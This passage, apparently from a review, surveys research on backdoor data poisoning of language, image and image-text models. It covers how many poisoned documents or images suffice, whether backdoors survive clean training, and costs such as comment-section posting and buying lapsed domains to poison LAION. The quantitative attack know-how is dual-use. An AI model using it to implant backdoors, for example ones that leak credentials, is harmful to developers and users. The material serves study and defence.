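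They used the gibberish backdoor again because it shows up during the main training run, without any chatbot training. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. To measure the result, the researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

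$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the text is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Gibberish scores far higher. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text looked noticeably worse.

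With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The researchers tested no numbers in between, so fewer than 250 may be enough.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

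The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. If the attack had required that share of the largest model's data, it would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Model size and clean data grew together, and larger models learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out a real dilution effect. However, the runs with half and double the data changed the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model, and the backdoor worked about equally well in all of them. The possible confusion of the two effects also matters little in practice, since developers who collect more data usually train larger models on it.

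Extrapolating to frontier models is a bigger step, because developers now train them on trillions of tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be a share nearly 40 times smaller than the smallest one that worked for Souly and colleagues. The trend across their four model sizes gives no sign that the attack would stop working at that share, but they did not test one that small.

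The two studies agree more closely in the number of poisoned tokens needed than in their headline percentages. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor clearly worked with one million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. The later study's gibberish backdoor worked with 420,000 and failed with 168,000.

### Batches, order and fine-tuning

At each training step, a network processes a group of samples, called a batch, and adjusts its parameters once. The effect of a fixed number of poisoned documents might therefore depend on how they are spread across batches and when in training they appear.

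To test this with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a public language model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had saved copies at many stages of training. This backdoor made the model switch from English to German. The researchers poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and poisoned samples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. After training on the same number of poisoned samples, models from different runs had similar attack success rates, even when one had also been trained on much more clean text.

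The model needed more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor when they were packed densely into batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning it takes a certain number of separate updates to the model, and a hundred poisoned samples in one batch contribute to only one update. An outsider's documents would normally be scattered thinly through a large corpus, which favours the attacker more than dense packing would.

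The researchers also inserted batches made entirely of poison at three points: about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and just before the end. With the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) held equal, the backdoor took hold after about four batches at all three points, so the amount of clean text already seen made no visible difference. Each batch held 1,024 samples, which puts the total at about 4,100 poisoned samples. Dense packing probably explains part of the gap from 250, and the different behaviour may explain some of it too. Timing may matter more in other settings. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison changed during training in four sizes of language model.

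Fine-tuning allowed a wider test of dilution. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. Again the poison count largely determined the attack success rate. They fitted a formula to the results, with $\beta$ for the poison count and $n$ for the size of the whole dataset:

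$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned samples for an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Dilution helps the defender, but the attacker needs only about four more samples when the dataset grows a hundredfold. The researchers point out that many other formulas would fit the same range, so the exact formula deserves little weight.

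In another test they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch languages. Between 50 and 90 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The learning rate made a larger difference than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned samples needed from 90 to 20. An attacker can't choose this setting and usually won't know it.

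The attack also depended on the order of the fine-tuning data, and worked best when the researchers mixed the poisoned samples in evenly. When all the poisoned samples came first, the clean samples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. Placing 100 poisoned samples at the end could still implant it, but not if the learning rate had shrunk by then, as it does in many real training runs.

### Other behaviours need other numbers

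Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, studied a more elaborate behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned as a software agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent leak the user's credentials, as well as do its normal work, once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger.

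No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even though 750 could be almost half of the dataset. Success was common with about 1,000 or more. The poisoned share of the dataset was a poor predictor of success. The backdoor succeeded in 22 of the 48 runs with a share between 25% and 35%, but in only 6 of the 17 runs between 35% and 45%.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data, although they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold. Their backdoor needed roughly ten times as many poisoned samples as the one that made GPT-3.5-Turbo switch languages. Possible explanations are that the behaviour was more complicated, that a date is a less conspicuous trigger than an odd phrase, and that the standard for success was higher. The study covers only one model size and one kind of attack, which isn't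 enough to separate these explanations.

Chance also had a large effect. Four runs used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in their random seeds, yet their success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Near the threshold, an attacker who gets the right number of samples into the data may still fail, and an outsider normally gets only one training run.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. An outsider who poisons a large public dataset will almost never face this problem, because the clean data vastly outnumber the poison.

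Clean examples can even be necessary for a backdoor to form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists made for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

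Clean examples of the number task probably strengthen the backdoor because they contain the task without the name Michael, so the model links the German to the name. If every example had both, nothing in the data would link the German to the name rather than the task. Clean examples of the same task helped the backdoor most, while unrelated material weakened it.

Clarke and colleagues used unusual poisoned samples that do not display the behaviour they teach, so their result doesn't mean that more data always helps an attacker. Still, a developer who trains on a suspicious batch alone and finds no effect can't conclude that the batch is harmless, because the same samples might work once they are mixed with clean ones.

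Samples also differ greatly between these studies. A poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' study contained hundreds of gibberish tokens, each of which the model had to learn to predict. A number list is much shorter, and an image with a class label gives the model only one answer to learn. There is no simple way to convert 250 documents into a number of images, so image models need their own experiments.

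### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues measured most of their backdoors immediately after the model had learned them. Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, using cleaner and more carefully chosen data, and this could remove the backdoor.

When the researchers trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the batches, even though the backdoor had at first worked almost perfectly with every mixture. They had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no rule. In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean samples after the poison brought the attack success rate close to zero.

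Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. Between 50 and 100 such samples made the backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo much weaker, and the full set almost eliminated the one in Pythia. But these samples taught the exact opposite of the backdoor, and developers have less reason to train against a behaviour they have never thought of. They do train models to refuse harmful requests, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for such requests didn't last.

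Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives a longer and more realistic sequence of clean training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The backdoor was meant to make an agent carry out an action of the attacker's choosing on the user's computer. They then gave the models clean training in three stages: example answers and computer tasks, preferences between safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards for completing tasks correctly.

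One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was a file path containing a certain company's name, which could easily occur in a user's own request. Each model attempted every test prompt 32 times. After all the clean training, the table shows how often at least one of the 32 attempts triggered the harmful action, and how often a single attempt did. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

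| Parameters | Trigger | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 92.7% figure, arguing that an agent in use will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt figure of 50.9% is a better guide to what happens on one occasion and is closer to the attack success rates in other studies.

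Repeated attempts help the attacker less than one might expect. In one run with the rare string, the action occurred in 4.0% of single attempts. If every prompt carried this risk independently, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on

$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^{32} \approx 73\%$$

of prompts. The measured figure was 20%, so the successes must have clustered on certain prompts. An attacker whose trigger appears in the wrong kind of request may wait a long time.

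The clean training did not weaken the strongest backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file path, the rate for 32 attempts averaged 30.2% before any of the clean stages, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Clean training taught it that format, and the rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Models without poison never took the harmful action, and poisoned models took it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger.

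These results come from documents that stated the connection between trigger and action as a fact, in ordinary prose. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, the largest model's rate for 32 attempts with the file path fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. A poison count therefore applies only to the form of poison tested.

Hu and colleagues' main result does not show that a few hundred documents can achieve this, because 0.1% of their corpus was 100 million tokens, almost 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Their lowest rate is a fairer comparison, since 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' documents. At that rate, the 4-billion-parameter model took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. The researchers tested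 this rate with only the rare string and trained only one model at it. A run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8% over 32 attempts, so chance has a large influence on such small figures.

They also made five runs with exactly 250 documents, across the three model sizes, and the backdoor never fired. But their documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so each run contained only around 50,000 poisoned tokens. The runs show that 250 documents are not always enough, but they don't contradict Souly and colleagues' result, which was for longer documents and a simpler behaviour and was measured before any later training.

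In this study, backdoors survived better in the larger models, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend with a different kind of poison. They biased models towards one of two competing companies, without a trigger, and then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the bias, while the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. Both trends may be real. Clean conversations often include ordinary comparisons and recommendations, which can correct a general bias, but they rarely contain an attacker's trigger. Neither study can settle what happens in models hundreds of times larger.

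Later training can also strengthen a backdoor. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, started with backdoored models that forwarded questions to an attacker's server on at most 0.2% of prompts. The attacker had set up the server to return correct answers, so using it earned the models higher rewards, and reinforcement learning on clean data raised the rate to 13–30% on unfamiliar prompts. A backdoor that was weaker before this training stayed dormant.

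### Documents that never reach the model

In most of these experiments, the researchers added poisoned samples directly to the training data. Real developers discard most of the web text they collect, so an attacker has to publish many more poisoned documents than the backdoor requires.

Graf and colleagues estimated how many for poison posted in the comment sections of websites. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on live sites. In their saved copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones and ran the results through the tools that prepared a public training corpus. The poison survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time. Then came filters for basic format, for English and for quality, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed all of them. Together this gives

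$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13% of attempts. Getting 250 poisoned pages into the corpus would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider it feasible with automated posting.

Most of these attempts would fail only because the page had no comment section, which matters little when a program makes the attempts automatically. However, the estimate assumes that every comment section accepts the poison and that no moderator removes it before the crawler arrives. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5% of poisoned pages, so most poisoned pages failed for reasons unrelated to the attack.

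Also, 250 such pages are not equivalent to Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, because the poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, compared with 1,680 tokens for a document. Comment sections are also poorly suited to long stretches of gibberish. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the claims that favoured one company over another.

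## Experiments on image classifiers and image-text models

Souly and colleagues found a near-constant poison count for language models, but whether it also holds for images may depend on the kind of model. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels and usually learns from pictures that someone has sorted. An image-text model learns from web pictures and their captions, and developers often reuse its image encoder as a backbone for other models. Outsiders can tamper with web pictures much more easily than with sorted ones.

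### Why one mismatched pair can matter

A common way to train image-text models is contrastive training, which OpenAI used for its CLIP model. An image network $f$ turns a picture $a$ into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text network $g$ does the same for a caption $b$. Training raises the similarity $\langle f(a), g(b) \rangle$ between each picture and its own caption, and lowers it between pictures and captions from different pairs. To classify a new picture $x$, the user writes a description $t_i$ of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and takes the best match:

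$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_i \, \langle g(t_i), f(x) \rangle.$$

This is called zero-shot classification, because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

In image-text models, captions serve as labels, so an image with a false caption works like a dirty-label sample. A photograph may appear only once in a web dataset, in which case no other pair contradicts its false caption, and the model trains on the same false pair in every pass through the data.

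In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) chose a picture, paired copies of it with captions from a wrong class, and added the pairs to CC3M, a set of 3 million captioned web images. With three such pairs, the trained model put the picture in that class, out of 1,000 possible classes, in 40% of trials. The captions had to vary because a model can fit a false pair by moving either the picture's embedding or the caption's, and moving the picture's is easier when it is paired with many different captions.

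This attack is targeted misclassification, which affects one picture and has no trigger. To create a reusable backdoor, Carlini and Terzis pasted a small checkerboard patch onto many different pictures and gave them captions from the target class. With 300 of these pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, the model classified other pictures with the patch as the target class about 50% of the time. The backdoor needed 100 times as many samples as the single-picture attack.

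### More clean data, same amount of poison

Carlini and Terzis also tried the single-picture attack on 15 million images from YFCC, a collection of photographs from Flickr. With fifteen poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded in 20% of trials. This was half the success rate with three pairs in CC3M, even though the poison rate was the same and the count was five times higher, so neither explains the drop by itself. The two datasets also differ in quality, and noisy captions may make false associations harder to learn.

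They ran a cleaner test with the backdoor, keeping the poison count fixed and changing the amount of data from a single dataset. Measuring the attack success rate precisely would have taken too many training runs, so they measured how much the patch makes unrelated pictures look alike to the model:

$$z = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{patch}} - \bar{s}_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{patch}}$ is the average similarity between the embeddings of two images with the patch, $\bar{s}_{\text{clean}}$ is the same average without the patch, and $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ is the standard deviation of the clean similarities. The formula in the paper divides by the variance, but the published scores fit division by the standard deviation. In one model trained with 300 poisoned pairs, the average similarity rose from about 0.1 to 0.78, an increase of five standard deviations.

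With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million, a sixtyfold increase. With 75, it kept its strength in datasets of up to 1 million pairs but weakened at 2 and 3 million, so enough clean data can weaken the attack when there are few poisoned pairs.

This is the best available evidence that the near-constant count extends to vision, but it only covers datasets of up to 3 million pairs, and LAION-400M is more than a hundred times larger. Carlini and Terzis shrank their dataset because enlarging it would have cost too much, and they used a model with only about 29 million parameters. Larger models might need fewer poisoned examples. In the same study, a model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

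Later work doesn't fill this gap. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the dataset but held the poison rate fixed, so the number of poisoned examples grew with the dataset. Attack success rose quickly and then levelled off. This fits the idea that an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples, but the test cannot separate the effect of that number from the other effects of a larger dataset.

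For ordinary classifiers, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, likewise kept the poisoning rate at 1% while changing the size of the dataset. Attack success should have stayed level if it depended only on the rate, or risen with the dataset if it depended only on the number of poisoned examples. They found no consistent trend across four attacks, all designed to leave the labels correct, so the near-constant count of poisoned examples may not apply to clean-label attacks.

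A decisive experiment would train image-text models on 3 million, 30 million, 300 million and 1 billion pairs, with 100, 300 and 1,000 patched pictures in each dataset. It would use the same number of passes over the data for every model, repeat each run with several random seeds, and measure the attack success rate directly. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours for each model trained on CC3M and 600 for each trained on YFCC. At that rate, one model trained on a billion pairs would take 33,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours on their hardware. The full experiment would be expensive for a university, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

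The experiment should also vary where the patch appears. With 75 poisoned pairs, Carlini and Terzis got a moderate effect when the patch was always in the upper left corner and almost none when they placed it at random. Above 300 pairs, random placement worked better and let the patch work anywhere in the image. A physical trigger, such as a sticker on a street sign, can appear anywhere in a camera's view, so an attacker who wants to use one probably needs more than 300 poisoned pairs.

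### Replacing pictures in LAION-400M

Someone who buys lapsed domains can replace the images hosted there but cannot change the captions in the dataset. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested whether the existing captions are enough for a poisoning attack. They used their own copy of LAION-400M so that nobody else received poisoned data.

They chose ten classes, including "apple", whose names appeared in the captions of at least 1,000 images on cheap lapsed domains. For each class, they replaced 1,000 of those images with a single unrelated picture. They also picked ten harmless pictures and substituted each one for 1,000 images that LAION had marked as unsafe, aiming to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag the harmless pictures. This filter compares a picture's embedding with those of a list of forbidden concepts. The domains for each attack cost at most $1,000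 in total.

The researchers then trained one model on the altered dataset, an OpenCLIP ViT-B-32 (an open version of CLIP), for 32 passes. The model assigned the chosen class to 60% of the first group of pictures, and the false "unsafe" flag worked for about 90% of the second group. (They give the second figure as 90% in one place and "above 90%" in another. With ten pictures, it presumably means nine.)

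Each picture's 1,000 copies made up 0.00025% of the dataset. To save money, the researchers tested all twenty pictures in one run, which therefore contained up to 20,000 poisoned images, or 0.005% of the dataset. The 60% success rate represents six pictures out of ten in that single run. With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The researchers didn't test fewer than 1,000 copies per picture, so the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough.

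The result is still the strongest demonstration that an outsider's access to a web-scale image dataset can change what a model does. Its main limitation is that the attacker controls the model's response to only one exact picture. That could be useful for getting a company's logo or a politician's portrait flagged as unsafe, but it is much less useful against a car, whose cameras never record exactly the same image twice. Schwarzschild and colleagues illustrated the problem with a different single-image attack, which succeeded in 92% of their baseline trials but only 7% when they flipped the target picture from left to right.

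Carlini and colleagues did not test a reusable backdoor. The success of 300 pairs in CC3M is not enough evidence to predict how many would be needed in a dataset of 408 million.

### Choosing which images to poison

An attacker who can poison only a few samples can choose them carefully. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image classifiers. The method uses a public backbone to compute an embedding for every candidate image. It then groups the embeddings into one cluster for each sample the attacker can poison, and the attacker poisons the image closest to the centre of each cluster. This puts the trigger on a wide variety of images, so the model is less likely to associate it with one kind of object or background.

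On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the researchers stamped a patch on 20 images and gave them a false label. The attack success rate averaged 81.2% over five runs when the images were chosen at random, and 98.3% when they were chosen by the clustering method. In six tests on three datasets, the clustering method beat random choice by 5 to 28 percentage points.

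The attackers in these tests could read the whole training set and relabel any image in it. Someone who buys domains can choose only among the images on those domains, but can still vary the replacements. Careful selection also helps less than it appears to, because 20 random images already worked most of the time. It might make a risky attack reliable, but it doesn't explain why so few samples are enough.

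False labels seem to matter more. Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, 25 times as many, but required correct labels and almost invisible changes. Five of the six attacks they tried succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials, and the sixth succeeded in 26%. The studies measured success differently, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much false labels help an attacker.

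Many papers report only a poison rate. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, for example, poisoned as little as 0.5% of their training sets, which is 250 images in CIFAR-10. The table converts published rates into counts.

| Study | Attack | Training set | Poison rate | Poison count | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | One picture | 3 million | 0.0001% | 3 | 40% |
| Carlini and Terzis | One picture | 15 million | 0.0001% | 15 | 20% |
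| Yao and colleagues | One picture | 1 million | 0.0035% | 35 | 95.8% |
| Carlini and colleagues | One picture | 408 million | 0.00025% | 1,000 | 60% |
| Carlini and Terzis | Patch backdoor | 3 million | 0.01% | 300 | 50% |
| Yang and colleagues | Patch backdoor | 50,000 | 0.04% | 20 | 98.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Patch backdoor | 100,000 | 0.15% | 150 | 93.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Patch backdoor | 50,000 | 0.5% | 250 | 100% |

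For attacks on one picture, the count is the number of poisoned samples per target. The backdoors in the table used between 20 and 300 samples, although their poisoning rates differ fiftyfold. The narrower range of counts is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers chose the counts in advance and mostly did not look for the minimum. The backdoor that used 20 images was also in a ten-class classifier, which is much easier to change than a model that has learned from millions of captions.

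### Poison in a small fine-tuning set

Most of these attacks poison a model's pretraining data. An attacker can instead target the smaller fine-tuning set, where a few samples make up a large share. But a small dataset is easier to inspect, and a developer is less likely to fill it from unknown websites.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this with a clean backbone and 2,500 fine-tuning images, 25 of them poisoned but correctly labelled. The developer left the backbone unchanged and trained only a new final layer. The best attack succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker had a copy of the exact backbone, but no attack exceeded 10% when the developer used a different backbone from the attacker's. Even clean public backbones therefore help attackers, who can download the same one the developer uses and design samples for it.

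Image-text models can also acquire backdoors during fine-tuning. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, a 2025 paper on removing backdoors, implanted them in pretrained CLIP models by fine-tuning on 500,000 pairs from CC3M. Of these pairs, 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned, five times as many as Carlini and Terzis used when training from scratch.

Recent work has moved on to vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in ordinary sentences. Many early backdoors made these models insert a fixed phrase. *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) showed that such phrases are easy to catch. A filter that deletes out-of-place words cut the success rates of two attacks from 98.2% to 1.8% and from 93.2% to 2.9%.

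One backdoor in an image-text model is triggered by faint random noise across the image and makes the model answer a different question from the one the user asked. In one example, a driving system asks for the closest object and the model names the second closest. The answer fits the scene, with no strange phrase or repeated sentence to reveal the attack.

To implant this behaviour, Tran and Nguyen first train a "teacher" copy of the model to answer the hidden question. They then train a second copy to imitate the teacher's outputs and attention patterns. The attacker therefore needs full control of the training, which a company releasing a poisoned model would have. *Phantasia* shows how inconspicuous a backdoor in such a model can be, but it does not estimate how many samples an outsider would have to slip into someone else's dataset.

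The attack in *CBV* (2026) is closer to data poisoning, because the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and knows nothing about the models that others will train on it. But unlike an outsider contributing to LAION or Mapillary, this attacker publishes the whole dataset and so can choose the poison rate.

### Whether a backdoor passes from a backbone to a new model

If an attacker poisons a public backbone and a developer then adapts it with clean images of traffic signs, the clean training may weaken the backdoor or leave it intact, as the language-model experiments showed.

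Carlini and Terzis tested the mildest kind of adaptation by freezing the poisoned image network and training a new classifier on its embeddings with 50,000 clean pictures. In the single-picture attack, the new classifier made the attacker's mistake whenever the zero-shot model did. The patch backdoor sometimes worked on the zero-shot model but not on the new classifier, possibly because the patch moved pictures closer to the target captions but not close enough to real pictures of the target class.

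Yao and colleagues fine-tuned both halves of their poisoned models on 100,000 clean pairs, using a method meant to break false associations. The attack's success rate for single pictures fell from 95.8% to 75.0%. They had also implanted a backdoor that made the model return pictures of boats when a search query contained a rare word. After fine-tuning, a boat still came first in 90.7% of these searches, down from 92.7%. However, the clean pairs came from the same collection as the original training data, so the fine-tuning did not adapt the models to a new task.

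The results for classifiers are very different. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored classifiers on a clean set 2% as large as the poisoned training set. On German traffic signs, with 0.5% of the training images poisoned, the success rate of an ordinary patch fell from 99.0% to 0.2%. They tested six established attacks on four datasets at three poison rates, and no attack had a success rate above 13.8% after fine-tuning. However, their fine-tuning method was designed to remove backdoors, and ordinary fine-tuning may remove less.

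Wang and colleagues' own attack still controlled the model's output on 31.5% to 100% of triggered images after the same treatment. It adds a faint pattern, computed separately for each image, that moves the image into a region where the model has seen few clean examples, so clean fine-tuning has little effect there. An attacker would have to alter the digital image to use this trigger, because a printed sticker cannot adapt its pattern to each camera frame.

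Abbasi and colleagues describe other attacks, including BadEncoder, in which models for several new tasks inherited a backdoor from a pretrained image network. In those attacks, the attacker tampered with the network directly and could design the backdoor to last. An outsider who can only add pictures to the pretraining data has much less control over where in the network the backdoor forms.

None of these experiments tests the whole sequence, in which poisoned web data is used to train a large backbone that is then fine-tuned on clean driving images. The attacker would also have to guess the later task. A backdoor that makes the backbone represent pictures as bananas is of little use if the developer's labels are all traffic signs. Some popular backbones, including the main DINOv3 network, are also trained without the captions that made these attacks so easy.

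## Mathematical results on the number of poisoned samples needed

An experiment shows how many poisoned samples were enough for one model and one dataset. Researchers have also analysed models simple enough to solve exactly, to learn why the number is often so small and whether it has to grow with the amount of clean data. Others, working on defences, have proved that a limited number of poisoned samples cannot change a model's answer.

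### Two clouds of points and a trigger

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, asked how strong a trigger must be when the attacker can poison only a small part of the data. They treat each sample as a point in space, just as an image can be represented by its list of pixel values. The two classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, shifts those points by a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction $v$, and relabels them as the other class. The direction $v$ is the trigger pattern, and $\alpha$ is its strength. For a yellow square, greater strength could mean a larger or brighter square. The two classes are equally large, so the poison rate is $\pi/2$ of the whole dataset.

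The model is a single neuron, and the sign of its output gives the class:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c.$$

The first term is a weighted sum of the pixels. The second is the square of how much of one pattern $u$ the image contains. Seddik and Seddik compared a version without the second term, which represents networks whose internal features stay fixed during training, with a version in which $u$ is tuned to the trigger, which represents networks that learn features.

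With fixed features, the poison tilts the weights $w$ towards the trigger by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A test image with the trigger contains the pattern at strength $\alpha$, so its score moves by about $\pi\alpha^2$. With learned features, the poison creates a squared term with $\beta$ proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and squaring the pattern contributes another $\alpha^2$, so the score moves by about $\pi\alpha^4$. An attacker who wants the same success rate with a smaller $\pi$ must keep the relevant product constant:

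$$\text{fixed features: } \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{learned features: } \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}.$$

An attacker with 100 times fewer poisoned samples needs a trigger $100^{1/2} = 10$ times stronger if the features are fixed, but only $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times stronger if the model learns them. In both cases the loss of clean accuracy shrinks with $\pi^2$, so a small attack would barely show up in ordinary testing.

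Seddik and Seddik chose the ideal $u$ in advance. When they instead learned $u$ through training, its overlap with the trigger was 60–95% of the maximum.

They checked the two laws on handwritten digits from MNIST (3 against 8), clothing from Fashion-MNIST (pullovers against coats) and CIFAR-10 (ships against birds). The fitted exponents were close to $-1/4$ and $-1/2$ on all three. On MNIST, with $\pi = 1\%$ and $\alpha = 1$, the attack success rate was 97% with learned features and 15% without. However, the training data were 10,000 artificial points drawn from Gaussian clouds with the same average and spread as each class of real images, so the check supports the algebra more than the assumption of Gaussian data. The smallest $\pi$ tested was 1%, or about 50 poisoned points in 10,000, a far higher rate than an outsider could reach in a web-scale dataset.

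The paper is also inconsistent about which patterns make good triggers. It recommends directions in which the data vary a lot, but under its formula a trigger is easiest to implant in directions where they vary least. The formula is probably right, because *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for a related linear model. A pattern that ordinary images almost never contain, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, is therefore a good choice.

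### From fractions to counts

Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found in language models. But their theorem assumes infinite data, in which a poison count has no meaning. To apply it to $m$ poisoned samples in a balanced dataset of $N$, one can substitute $\pi = 2m/N$. The quantity that decides the attack's success is then proportional to

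$$\pi\alpha^4 = \frac{2m\alpha^4}{N}.$$

If $m$ and $\alpha$ stay the same while $N$ grows, this quantity falls and the attack weakens. To keep $m$ constant, the trigger's strength must grow in proportion to $N^{1/4}$. Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 22 times as much data as their smallest, so by this formula it should have needed a trigger about 2.2 times stronger. They used the same trigger phrase throughout, and 250 documents were still enough.

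The mismatch does not refute the theorem, because a language model is very different from a single neuron and the backdoors exceeded the researchers' threshold by a wide margin, so some weakening could have gone unnoticed. With fixed features, the trigger would have had to become 4.7 times stronger, so feature learning brings the theory closer to the experiments. The theorem is consistent with a near-constant number of poisoned samples over a limited range, but it does not imply one.

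An attacker also can't always use a stronger trigger. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the trigger has the same strength in training and in use. Flynn and colleagues instead fixed its strength in use, since a sticker on a stop sign can only be so large, and varied its strength in training. As the trigger in training got stronger, attack success rose and then fell. When that trigger is very strong, the model can fit the poisoned samples while giving the trigger little weight, so the weaker trigger in use has little effect. Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak in a standard image network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison.

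Their formula for training with squared error also implies that, at low poison rates, the model's maximum sensitivity to the trigger is proportional to the square root of the rate. With a hundredth as many poisoned samples, a sticker of fixed size would have a tenth of the effect, even if the attacker chose the best trigger strength for training.

### Spare capacity and strong features

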